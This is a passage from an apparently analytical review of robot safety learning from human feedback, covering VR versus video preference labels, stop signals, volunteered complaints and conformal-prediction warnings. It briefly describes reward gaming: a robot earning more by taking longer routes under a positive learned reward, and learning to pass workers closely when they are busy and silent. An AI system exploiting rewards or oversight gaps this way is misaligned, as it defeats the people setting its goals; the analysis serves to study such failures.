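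Each participant judged a sample of 25 pairs on all three displays. In VR, they stood where the simulated person was. The first-person video showed the view from the same spot, with the camera following the robot. The top-down video showed the whole route from above, with a wooden mannequin in the person's place. The two clips in each pair played one after the other, and participants had to choose one without replaying them or declaring a tie. The order of the displays and of the pairs was random. This produced 2,325 answers, or 775 per display.

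The same people gave the same number of answers about the same clips on every display. VR and first-person video also share a viewpoint, so comparing these two comes closest to isolating the effect of being in the scene.

Participants felt more confident in their judgements with VR than with either video, and 81% ranked VR the most useful of the three. But confidence is a poor measure of label quality. In the robot-arm study by Lyu and colleagues, people using the plain interface were less consistent than those using the new one, but not significantly less confident.

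### How often people changed their answers

Answers given in VR matched those given for top-down video on 69.2% of pairs and those given for first-person video on 68.6%. Answers for the two kinds of video matched on 67.0%. De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change with the display and advise against switching displays while collecting preferences.

To support that conclusion, they would need to know how often a person gives the same answer twice on the same display. Suppose the display has no effect at all, but people pick the clip they don't really prefer with probability $e$, independently each time. Two answers match when both are right or both are wrong:

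$$P(\text{match}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2.$$

With $e = 0.19$, this gives 0.69, so an error rate of about 19% would produce the observed agreement even if the display had no effect.

Two other studies give an idea of whether a 19% error rate is realistic. Lyu and colleagues found 79% repeat agreement with their plain interface, which corresponds to an error rate of 12%. If that rate also applied here, the display would have to reverse people's real preferences on about 17% of pairs to bring agreement down to 69%. But Lyu and colleagues' labellers watched the two videos side by side and could replay them, which probably made mistakes rarer. They also seem to have been allowed to declare a tie.

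The other benchmark is lower. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare pairs of chatbot answers and judge the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. The rate was 74% when they had first judged one answer much better and 59% when they had judged it slightly better. Some of the mismatches may be cases where people answered "about the same" the second time, which the robot study didn't allow. Judging text is also a different task, but the result shows that agreement can be this low even when the display stays the same. Depending on which benchmark is closer to the robot study, the display changed about a sixth of people's real preferences or almost none.

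The three agreement rates also show on which display people's answers most often differed from their answers on the other two. Everyone chose between A and B on all three displays, so for each pair, either all three of a person's answers matched or exactly one differed.

| Answers to the same pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same on all three displays | 52.4% |
| VR differed from both videos | 14.6% |
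| Top-down video differed from the other two | 16.2% |
| First-person video differed from the other two | 16.8% |

The VR answers differed from the rest slightly less often than the other answers did, although the gaps are small enough to be chance. If being in the scene had a large effect of its own, the VR answers should have differed most often.

The researchers also note considerable variation between participants, but much of this is expected with only 25 pairs per person. Even if everyone had the same underlying rate of agreement, chance would give the individual rates a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 9.6 points for the comparison of VR with top-down video, so chance could account for most of it. It was 11.8 and 14.2 points for the two comparisons involving first-person video, which suggests that some people coped with that view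 better than others.

### The pull towards longer routes

When people chose different routes in VR and on video, the route they chose in VR tended to be longer and less direct, and sometimes left more room between the robot and the person. This is better evidence than the agreement rates that the display affected people's choices. If people made mistakes equally often on every display, the mistakes would cancel out, and neither display would favour longer routes.

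Unequal error rates could still produce the pattern, but the following example doesn't match the table above on how often VR or either video is the odd one out. Suppose everybody prefers the shorter route but picks the wrong clip 25% of the time in VR and 12% of the time on video. The answers would match on 69% of pairs, and the VR choice would be the longer route in 22 of every 31 disagreements. VR would be the odd one out on about 20% of pairs, compared with 11% for each video.

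The shift may well be real, but the evidence for it is weak. Each person contributed only about eight disagreements to each comparison of displays, and the researchers looked at six properties of the routes. They didn't test these differences for significance because they hadn't controlled how the two clips in a pair differed. For the same reason, it's hard to tell whether people in VR wanted more distance from the robot or just minded a detour less.

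### Three sets of answers, three policies

The researchers trained a separate reward model on each display's 775 answers. Any two of these training sets contained the same clips and differed in roughly 240 to 255 labels. Each policy then trained on a weighted sum,

$$r = 0.2\,\hat r + 0.8\,r_{\text{task}},$$

where $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $r_{\text{task}}$ is a hand-written one. The hand-written reward pays the robot for reaching the goal and penalises delay, collisions, loops and jerky movement. A baseline policy trained on $r_{\text{task}}$ alone.

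The table gives results over 1,000 simulated runs per policy. The researchers used the area under the path to measure how far the robot strayed from a direct route.

| | VR | Top-down video | First-person video | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance to the person | 1.33 m | 1.20 m | 1.28 m | 1.25 m |
| Runs ending in a collision | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Time | 9.6 s | 9.7 s | 11.0 s | 9.8 s |
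| Path length | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 5.4 m | 4.9 m |
| Area under the path | 2.2 m² | 1.8 m² | 3.4 m² | 2.1 m² |
| Total turning | 3.2 rad | 3.1 rad | 4.1 rad | 2.8 rad |

De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that the VR policy best balanced efficiency and safety, since it kept the most distance from the person without taking longer. They also say the first-person policy prioritised safety, citing its low collision rate.

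The collision rates can't support that second claim. If the runs are independent and about 5.4% of them end in a collision, the standard error of the difference between two policies is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.054 \times 0.946}{1000}} \approx 0.010,$$

or one percentage point. The largest difference in the table is 0.9 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the researchers would have needed about 10,000 runs per policy. Taken at face value, the collision rates would also count against VR, because the baseline collided less often than the VR policy did.

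The labels were unlikely to reduce collisions because none of the clips contained one, so the reward models never learned how people judge them. The policies had to learn to avoid collisions mainly from the penalty in the hand-written reward.

The differences in distance and time are probably too large to come from the choice of test scenes. The paper doesn't report their spread, but if the smallest distance to the person varied from run to run with a standard deviation of half a metre, the standard error of a difference would be about 2 centimetres. The VR policy's lead over the baseline was 8 centimetres.

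Training also involves many random choices, and more test runs cannot remove their effect. Researchers normally repeat reinforcement learning with different starting points, called seeds, to see how much the result varies. The paper mentions no repeats. In the cost-limit experiments, some differences between methods were small compared with the variation between seeds. A second policy trained on the same VR answers might therefore have kept a different distance from the person.

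The first-person policy is a reason to take this seriously. People chose shorter, more direct routes on video than in VR, so the policies trained on video answers should have driven more directly than the VR policy. The top-down policy did, but the first-person policy took the longest routes of all.

Luck in training or the learned reward's zero point could explain the mismatch. If the learned reward is slightly positive at most moments, the robot gets more reward for taking longer, like the delivery van that did better by driving around forever. If $\hat r$ averaged 0.5, each extra step would add 0.1 to the robot's total reward after weighting, though the time penalty would offset some or all of that.

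The existing data would allow a useful check. For each person and pair, a program could pick one of the three displays' answers at random. It could then train a policy on the mixture and repeat the process several times. If the resulting policies differed as much as the three in the table do, the display would not be needed to explain those differences. Having the participants judge the finished policies would also help, by showing whether people who answered in VR prefer the VR policy.

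*Learning Personalized and Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (de Heuvel, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, lists effects of the display on user experience, preference consistency and policy alignment. The evidence for the effect on user experience is good. The study didn't measure how consistently people answered within a display, and the evidence for the effect on the policies seems to come from one training run per policy.

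### Meeting a large vehicle in person and in VR

De Heuvel and colleagues asked people which run they preferred, not which was safer, and compared VR only with video. In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs*, Howey, Schreiter and colleagues (2026) asked about safety directly and compared VR with a physical encounter, but they did not train a policy on the answers. AGVs, or automated guided vehicles, are driverless trucks that carry goods around factories and warehouses.

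Ten workers from a forklift factory in Hamburg stood still while a converted warehouse truck drove towards them. It slowed from 1.6 to 0.8 metres per second, flashed an amber light and steered around them. The workers experienced three routes, which the researchers called aggressive, medium and calm, both with the factory's real truck and in a VR copy. During each run, they squeezed a trigger harder the more threatened they felt. Afterwards they rated the encounter on a five-point scale from "much too unsafe" to "much safer than necessary".

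| Route | Runs in which workers squeezed the trigger (in person / VR) | Average time squeezed (in person / VR) |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 75% / 90% | 3.8 s / 6.4 s |
| Medium | 50% / 40% | 1.1 s / 1.8 s |
| Calm | 20% / 30% | 0.9 s / 2.4 s |

The workers felt less safe in VR, where their safety ratings were 0.7 points lower on average. The median rating for the calm route was 3 in VR and 4 in person. They also tended to report that the virtual vehicle seemed closer and faster. Three said they felt less safe in VR even though they knew nothing could hit them.

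The size of this gap is very uncertain, because only ten people took part and the standard deviations of their squeezing times are about as large as the averages or larger. The paper also doesn't report whether workers met the real or the virtual vehicle first, so some of the difference could come from getting used to the vehicle. All ten worked for the company that makes the truck, which may have made them more willing to trust it.

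Safety ratings rose from the aggressive route to the calm one on both the real and the virtual vehicle, but the level of the ratings was less stable than this order. If VR adds the same amount of felt danger, $k$, to every clip, it leaves safety comparisons unchanged but shifts yes/no answers. For example, people would call a clip whose learned cost is 0.5 below the limit safe with probability 0.62 when $k$ is 0, and 0.38 when $k$ is 1. Safety comparisons made in VR might therefore carry over to the physical robot, while a cost limit learned from yes/no answers in VR would be stricter than the same people would set in person. In the truck study, the shift wasn't perfectly even, since the gap in median ratings was largest for the calm route, so comparisons may not carry over exactly either.

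The same concern applies to the distances that workers chose. They could move the truck's turning points in VR and test the new route as often as they liked. This gave their preferences directly in metres, whereas researchers in the battlefield-ambulance experiment fitted a personal safety parameter to ratings. The workers generally wanted the truck to pass at 1.5 to 2 metres and to start turning early. But the truck seemed closer in VR, so they may have asked for more room than they would want in person. Howey and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which people let physical robots come closer than virtual ones.

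This also affects how to interpret the longer routes that people chose in VR in the Turtlebot study. People may have chosen them because VR gave them a better sense of the space, or because the headset made the robot seem nearer than it was. To find out, researchers would need to have the same people judge the same routes on video, in VR and beside a physical robot. If VR exaggerates closeness, a robot trained on VR answers would waste some time on detours. It would be more worrying if video understates closeness, because a robot trained on video answers would then pass closer to people than they want.

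## Prompted answers, volunteered complaints and stop signals

The forklift workers in Hamburg squeezed a trigger when they felt threatened, without being asked. In most of the other studies, a program or a researcher decided when to ask. Coroiu and colleagues compared the two arrangements in their crate-sorting experiment and concluded that people's answers reflect their sense of safety much better when they choose when to give them. But people who chose when to answer did so less often, and a robot that learns from them has to interpret the periods when they give no answer.

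### Sorting crates beside a robot

Participants wore a VR headset and stood at a workstation in a virtual workshop. A humanoid robot brought them crates, which they sorted by the colour of the objects inside. The robot then took the sorted crates to a conveyor belt. Two other robots crossed its path. A safety stop halted the robot if it came within one metre of a person or another robot, so it never collided with anyone.

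Both groups answered the same question, "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?", by choosing a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. For one group, the question popped up for every third crate that reached the conveyor belt. The other group could open it at any time with a button on the controller. Each session lasted up to 15 minutes, and afterwards participants filled in questionnaires about how safe and how much in control they had felt, and how demanding the work had been.

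The researchers recruited 48 people from their own institute, which studies AI safety and security, and randomly assigned them to the groups. They excluded four who gave no feedback. The paper reports that 21 of the remaining 44 were in the prompted group and 23 in the other, but its averages only correspond to whole numbers of answers if those figures are swapped.

| | Prompted | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|
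| Answers per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of answers that were thumbs-up | 93% | 78% |
| Thumbs-down per person (approximate) | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Expected thumbs-up share for someone who felt one unit less safe | 93% | 55% |

The third row multiplies the averages in the first two. By that estimate, volunteers complained about twice as often per person, though they gave little more than half as many answers. The last row applies the paper's statistical model to each group's average, using the normalised score from the safety questionnaire. Volunteers who felt less safe gave noticeably fewer thumbs-up, while the prompted group's answers hardly depended on how safe people felt. The difference between the two slopes was 1.0 (95% credible interval 0.13 to 1.9), which is good evidence of a difference, though its size is very uncertain.

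Prompting produced more answers without a detectable increase in workload. However, the interval for the difference in workload ran from −0.78 to 0.48 on a normalised scale, so there could be a moderate difference in either direction.

### Did volunteers notice more danger?

Coroiu and colleagues also say that volunteered feedback was more sensitive to safety violations. To support this, they measured physical threat as the inverse of the time left before a collision. For each answer, they took the highest value in the five seconds before the question opened.

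This evidence is much weaker. The groups differed by 0.16 in how their answers tracked the threat to the participant, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.35. If the model codes a thumbs-up as 1, which would match how the paper reports its averages, the sign is also wrong for the claim, because prompted people would have given slightly fewer thumbs-up as the threat rose and volunteers slightly more. For threats to the other robots, the estimate is in the direction the researchers expected, but its interval runs from −4 to 1.8. The experiment therefore links volunteered answers to people's overall feeling of safety, but doesn't show that those answers picked out the most dangerous moments.

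The researchers offer three possible reasons why prompted answers were so positive. The question appeared just after participants had finished some work, which may have put them in an approving mood. They may also have judged only the last few seconds and overlooked whatever had bothered them earlier. Finally, the word "sufficient" may have discouraged complaints, because the safety stop prevented every collision and so the distance was always technically sufficient.

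Both groups answered the same question, so its wording alone can't explain the difference between them, though it may have suppressed complaints in both. To separate the other two explanations from the act of volunteering, researchers could record when volunteers open the question and prompt a second group at those moments. If the second group's answers also tracked how safe they felt, good timing would be enough to get such answers, without volunteering.

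Participants rated their safety after the session, so another possible explanation is that those who had volunteered complaints gave the robot low ratings to stay consistent. Coroiu and colleagues didn't train a policy on the answers, so it is unknown whether a robot would learn more from five volunteered answers than from nine prompted ones.

### What silence means

The four people who gave no feedback were probably all in the volunteer group, because everyone outside that group was asked a question. They may have been content, too busy, or unaware that anything was wrong. Removing them makes sense when comparing answers, but a warehouse robot would have to work with people like them.

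When people give feedback only when prompted, their silence between prompts carries no information, and an ignored prompt is a missing answer. When people volunteer feedback, silence could mean either that the robot behaved well or that the person didn't speak up. Treating all silence as approval makes the robot look safer than people think it is, by an amount that depends on what they were doing at the time.

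Suppose a robot passes a worker closely 100 times while the worker is watching and 100 times while the worker is busy. If asked about every pass, the worker would call 60 in each set too close. The worker complains about half of those 60 when watching and a tenth when busy. The learned cost $\hat C$ is again shifted so that the limit falls at 0, so $\hat C$ is the logarithm of the ratio of unsafe to safe labels.

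| | Worker watching | Worker busy |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the worker would call too close | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Complaints | 30 | 6 |
| Learned cost if the worker judged every pass | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Learned cost if silence counts as approval | −0.85 | −2.75 |

Close passes are over the limit by the worker's full judgements. If silence counts as approval, the same passes fall within the limit, and the robot also learns that the best time to pass closely is when the worker is busy. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the worker would still complain at the same low rate.

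Ignoring silence can cause the opposite error. If the watching worker also gave a thumbs-up to 2 of the 40 acceptable passes, counting only the volunteered answers would give 30 complaints and 2 approvals, and so a learned cost of 2.71. A better approach is to estimate how often people speak up when something is wrong. Thirty complaints imply 60 bad passes if people report half of them, and six complaints imply the same number if people report a tenth. A designer could estimate those rates by adding a few prompts at random moments, which would combine the two methods the crate experiment kept separate.

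### A model of when people stop a robot

A stop signal is a volunteered complaint that takes effect immediately. If nobody stops a run, it may still have been unsafe, because people may not have noticed the problem.

Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a formula for the chance that a watching person stops a robot:

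$$P(\text{stop} \mid s, \pi) = 1 - \exp\!\Big(-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big).$$

The sum is the danger that the person expects if the robot continues from situation $s$ under policy $\pi$. Each step has a danger $c$, and later steps count for less. The parameters $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe the person, who stops the robot earlier if either is higher. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the robot is five steps from a single hazard with a danger of 1. A person with $\gamma = 0.8$ stops it with probability 0.28, and a more far-sighted person with $\gamma = 0.98$ with probability 0.60.

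The program stores runs without a stop as "safe-feedback". Because the formula also gives the probability of no stop, one such run counts as only weak evidence of safety. The person with $\gamma = 0.8$ would stay silent 72% of the time even if the hazard were real. Ten independent silences at that point would then have a probability of only 4%, so after ten the program would give the hazard a low probability. But the formula has no term for inattention. If the person looked away half the time, ten silences would have a probability of 22%, and the probability the program gave the hazard would be far too low.

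A simulated teacher that followed this formula trained an agent to reach a goal while avoiding five hazards. The agent received 1,000 pieces of feedback and earned about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without a teacher. Since the learner assumed the same formula that the teacher used, the experiment tests the learning method, not whether the formula describes people accurately.

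Poletti and colleagues asked 100 volunteers to watch nine videos of an agent and report whether and when they would stop it. They plotted the results for four of the videos. In three of these, the median stopping time was close to the formula's prediction for at least one of four values of $\gamma$. This is a lenient test, because a different value could fit each video. The volunteers also had no other task, unlike a worker who is sorting crates.

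### From a few stops to a warning

People rarely need to stop a robot that already works fairly well, so a learning method may have only a few dozen stops to learn from. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) turn these few stops into a warning system with a guaranteed miss rate. A person watches recorded or simulated runs and ends each one when it first looks unsafe. The program stores the robot's state at that moment, such as a drone's position, tilt and velocity, and later warns whenever the robot comes within a distance $r$ of any stored state.

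Conformal prediction, a statistical method that assumes very little about the data, sets that distance. For each of the $N$ stops, the program measures the distance to the nearest other stop and sorts the results from smallest to largest. If the designer will accept missing a share $\epsilon$ of future stops, $r$ is the $k$th distance in the list, where

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil.$$

With 25 stops and an accepted miss rate of 20%, $r$ is the 21st smallest distance. The reasoning is that if the next stop comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The researchers prove that

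$$P(\text{no warning} \mid \text{the person would have stopped the run}) \le \epsilon.$$

This guarantee holds for any number of stops $N$, as long as $\epsilon$ is at least $1/(N+1)$. With 25 stops, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 3.8%. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of stops, so the miss rate for any particular set may be somewhat higher or lower.

The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a system that warned constantly would satisfy it. To reduce them, Feldman and colleagues also compare each new state with states from runs that nobody stopped. This treats silence as approval, but fairly harmlessly, because the system would still catch the promised share of the person's future stops even if some of those runs were in fact dangerous. However, the guarantee covers only agreement with that person. If they never notice a hazard, they never stop the robot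 for it, and failing to warn about it doesn't count as a miss.

One of the researchers watched videos from a simulated drone's camera and stopped 45 of 200 runs because the drone seemed unlikely to get through a gate. The program learned from 30 of these stops and 100 uninterrupted runs. Its miss rate on the remaining runs, averaged over 20 random splits of the data, stayed below the chosen level.

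### When the robot changes

The guarantee depends on future errors resembling the recorded ones. With 25 recorded stops, the share of errors guaranteed to be caught falls from 90% to 72% if a tenth of the errors occur in new situations. The researchers tested this by varying which half of a room a simulated drone started in. When all the recorded stops came from one half, the system missed many more errors as starts in the other half became common. The miss rate stayed near its 5% target when the stops came from both halves, even unevenly.

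Improving the robot also changes its errors. If the planner is forbidden from entering the region that triggers warnings, the robot makes its mistakes just outside that region. In a simulation with unknown obstacles, a drone's original policy crashed in 52% of runs, and forbidding the region reduced this to 32% of 50 test runs. Feldman and colleagues cut crashes to 14% by leaving the policy alone until its plan entered the region, then steering the drone towards the nearest recorded safe run. The program, not a person, made all 25 stops in this experiment, by ending runs when the drone collided with something.

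This backup relies on people's silence much more than the warning does. If a person misses a danger in a recorded run, the robot may later steer towards that run for safety.

For the test on a real drone, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52, for example when the drone flew low over a table or through a ladder. The researchers set $\epsilon$ to 0.096 so unwarned errors would occur in about 0.096 × 0.52 = 5% of flights. The modified drone then made 30 real flights between six pairs of start and goal points. It flew higher over the table and went around the ladder, and the warning score mostly stayed below the threshold. The researchers compared these flights only with simulations of the original policy, so the size of the improvement on the real drone is unknown.

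The method can also keep people's standards separate. If two labellers stop the robot in different places, the program can build a region for each and warn when the robot is in either, so it always applies the standard of whichever labeller is more cautious about that place. But in Lin and Brown's extension to different tolerances, the shared limit was set by the most permissive labeller.

### Nudging the robot

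A person who sees a robot heading for trouble can push it away instead of stopping it. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses only the direction of the push, such as "up" or "left". The robot's planner has a safety rule with unknown weights, and each correction rules out the weights under which that push would have made no sense. Because the robot always tries weights near the centre of those that remain, every correction removes at least a fraction $1/r$ of the possibilities, where $r$ is the number of unknown weights. Fifteen people used the method on a real robot arm that had to pour water into a sink while moving past it. They succeeded in 84% of trials, averaging about seven corrections in the successful ones. Success meant getting more than 50 grams of water into the sink, which isn't a direct measure of safety.

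The method assumes that people correct a robot while it is still safe, so each correction also rules out any safety rule that the robot's current plan would break. A late correction can therefore permanently eliminate the right rule. The learned rule can also be wrong in places where people make few corrections. In a simulated game, people had to guide a drone through a gate to targets placed above it. Nearly all their corrections came near the top edge, and the learned boundary was accurate there but wrong at the bottom. Xie and colleagues expect that a drone with this rule would fail if it had to reach a target below the gate.

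### Choosing when and how to ask

If people speak up only where trouble occurs, a robot can ask them about other situations. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026) describes a robot that chooses which situations to ask about and the form of the question. The robot learns a penalty for side effects, such as knocking over a vase on the way to a goal, and classes each action as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful.

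The program first groups similar situations. It asks more often about groups where the latest answers differed most from its predictions, while still sampling every group. It chooses a format based on how much it learned from that format last time, how likely the person is to answer and how much effort an answer takes, with a bonus for formats it has rarely received. Early on it might ask for a demonstration, and later for a quick yes or no. It stops when its predictions match the answers closely enough or when it reaches its limit on questions.

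When a person doesn't answer a question, the program adds no label and leaves its estimate of that format's value unchanged, so the robot doesn't take a busy person's silence as satisfaction. Before it receives any answers, however, it treats every action as safe.

In some of the formats, when the person picks the safer of two actions, the program labels the other one unacceptable and gives it the severe penalty, even if both were harmless. The comparison shows only which action is safer, not whether either is unacceptable. The program also penalizes any robot action that differs from a demonstration in the same way. A robot trained mostly on such answers could learn to avoid good routes.

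In three simulated tasks with computer-generated answers, the method had side-effect penalties similar to or lower than those of the alternatives, which included choosing the format that took people the least effort, choosing the format most likely to get an answer, and choosing situations at random. It didn't slow the robots' tasks much. In one task, the robot had to push a box across hazard zones and could avoid harm by wrapping the box first.

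The researchers then had 30 people, aged 18 to 72, teach a real robot arm to deliver a soft toy and a rigid box past fragile objects. Participants could approve or reject an action, pick the safer of two, move the arm to correct it, or demonstrate a safe move. Each person tried four learning methods: the full one, a version that asked about random situations, a version that always asked for demonstrations, and an earlier method that chose among feedback formats based on how reliably the person answers in each. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* concludes that the full method obtained informative answers and sped up learning.

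That study measured unsafe outcomes by the number and severity of collisions, using the researchers' own definitions. Hitting a vase counted as mild with the toy and severe with the box, and participants saw examples of safe and harmful runs beforehand. This gave a clear standard for scoring the robot's behaviour, but it also meant that participants were mostly applying the researchers' idea of harm. The study is therefore a better test of how efficiently a robot can ask than of what people would complain about unprompted.
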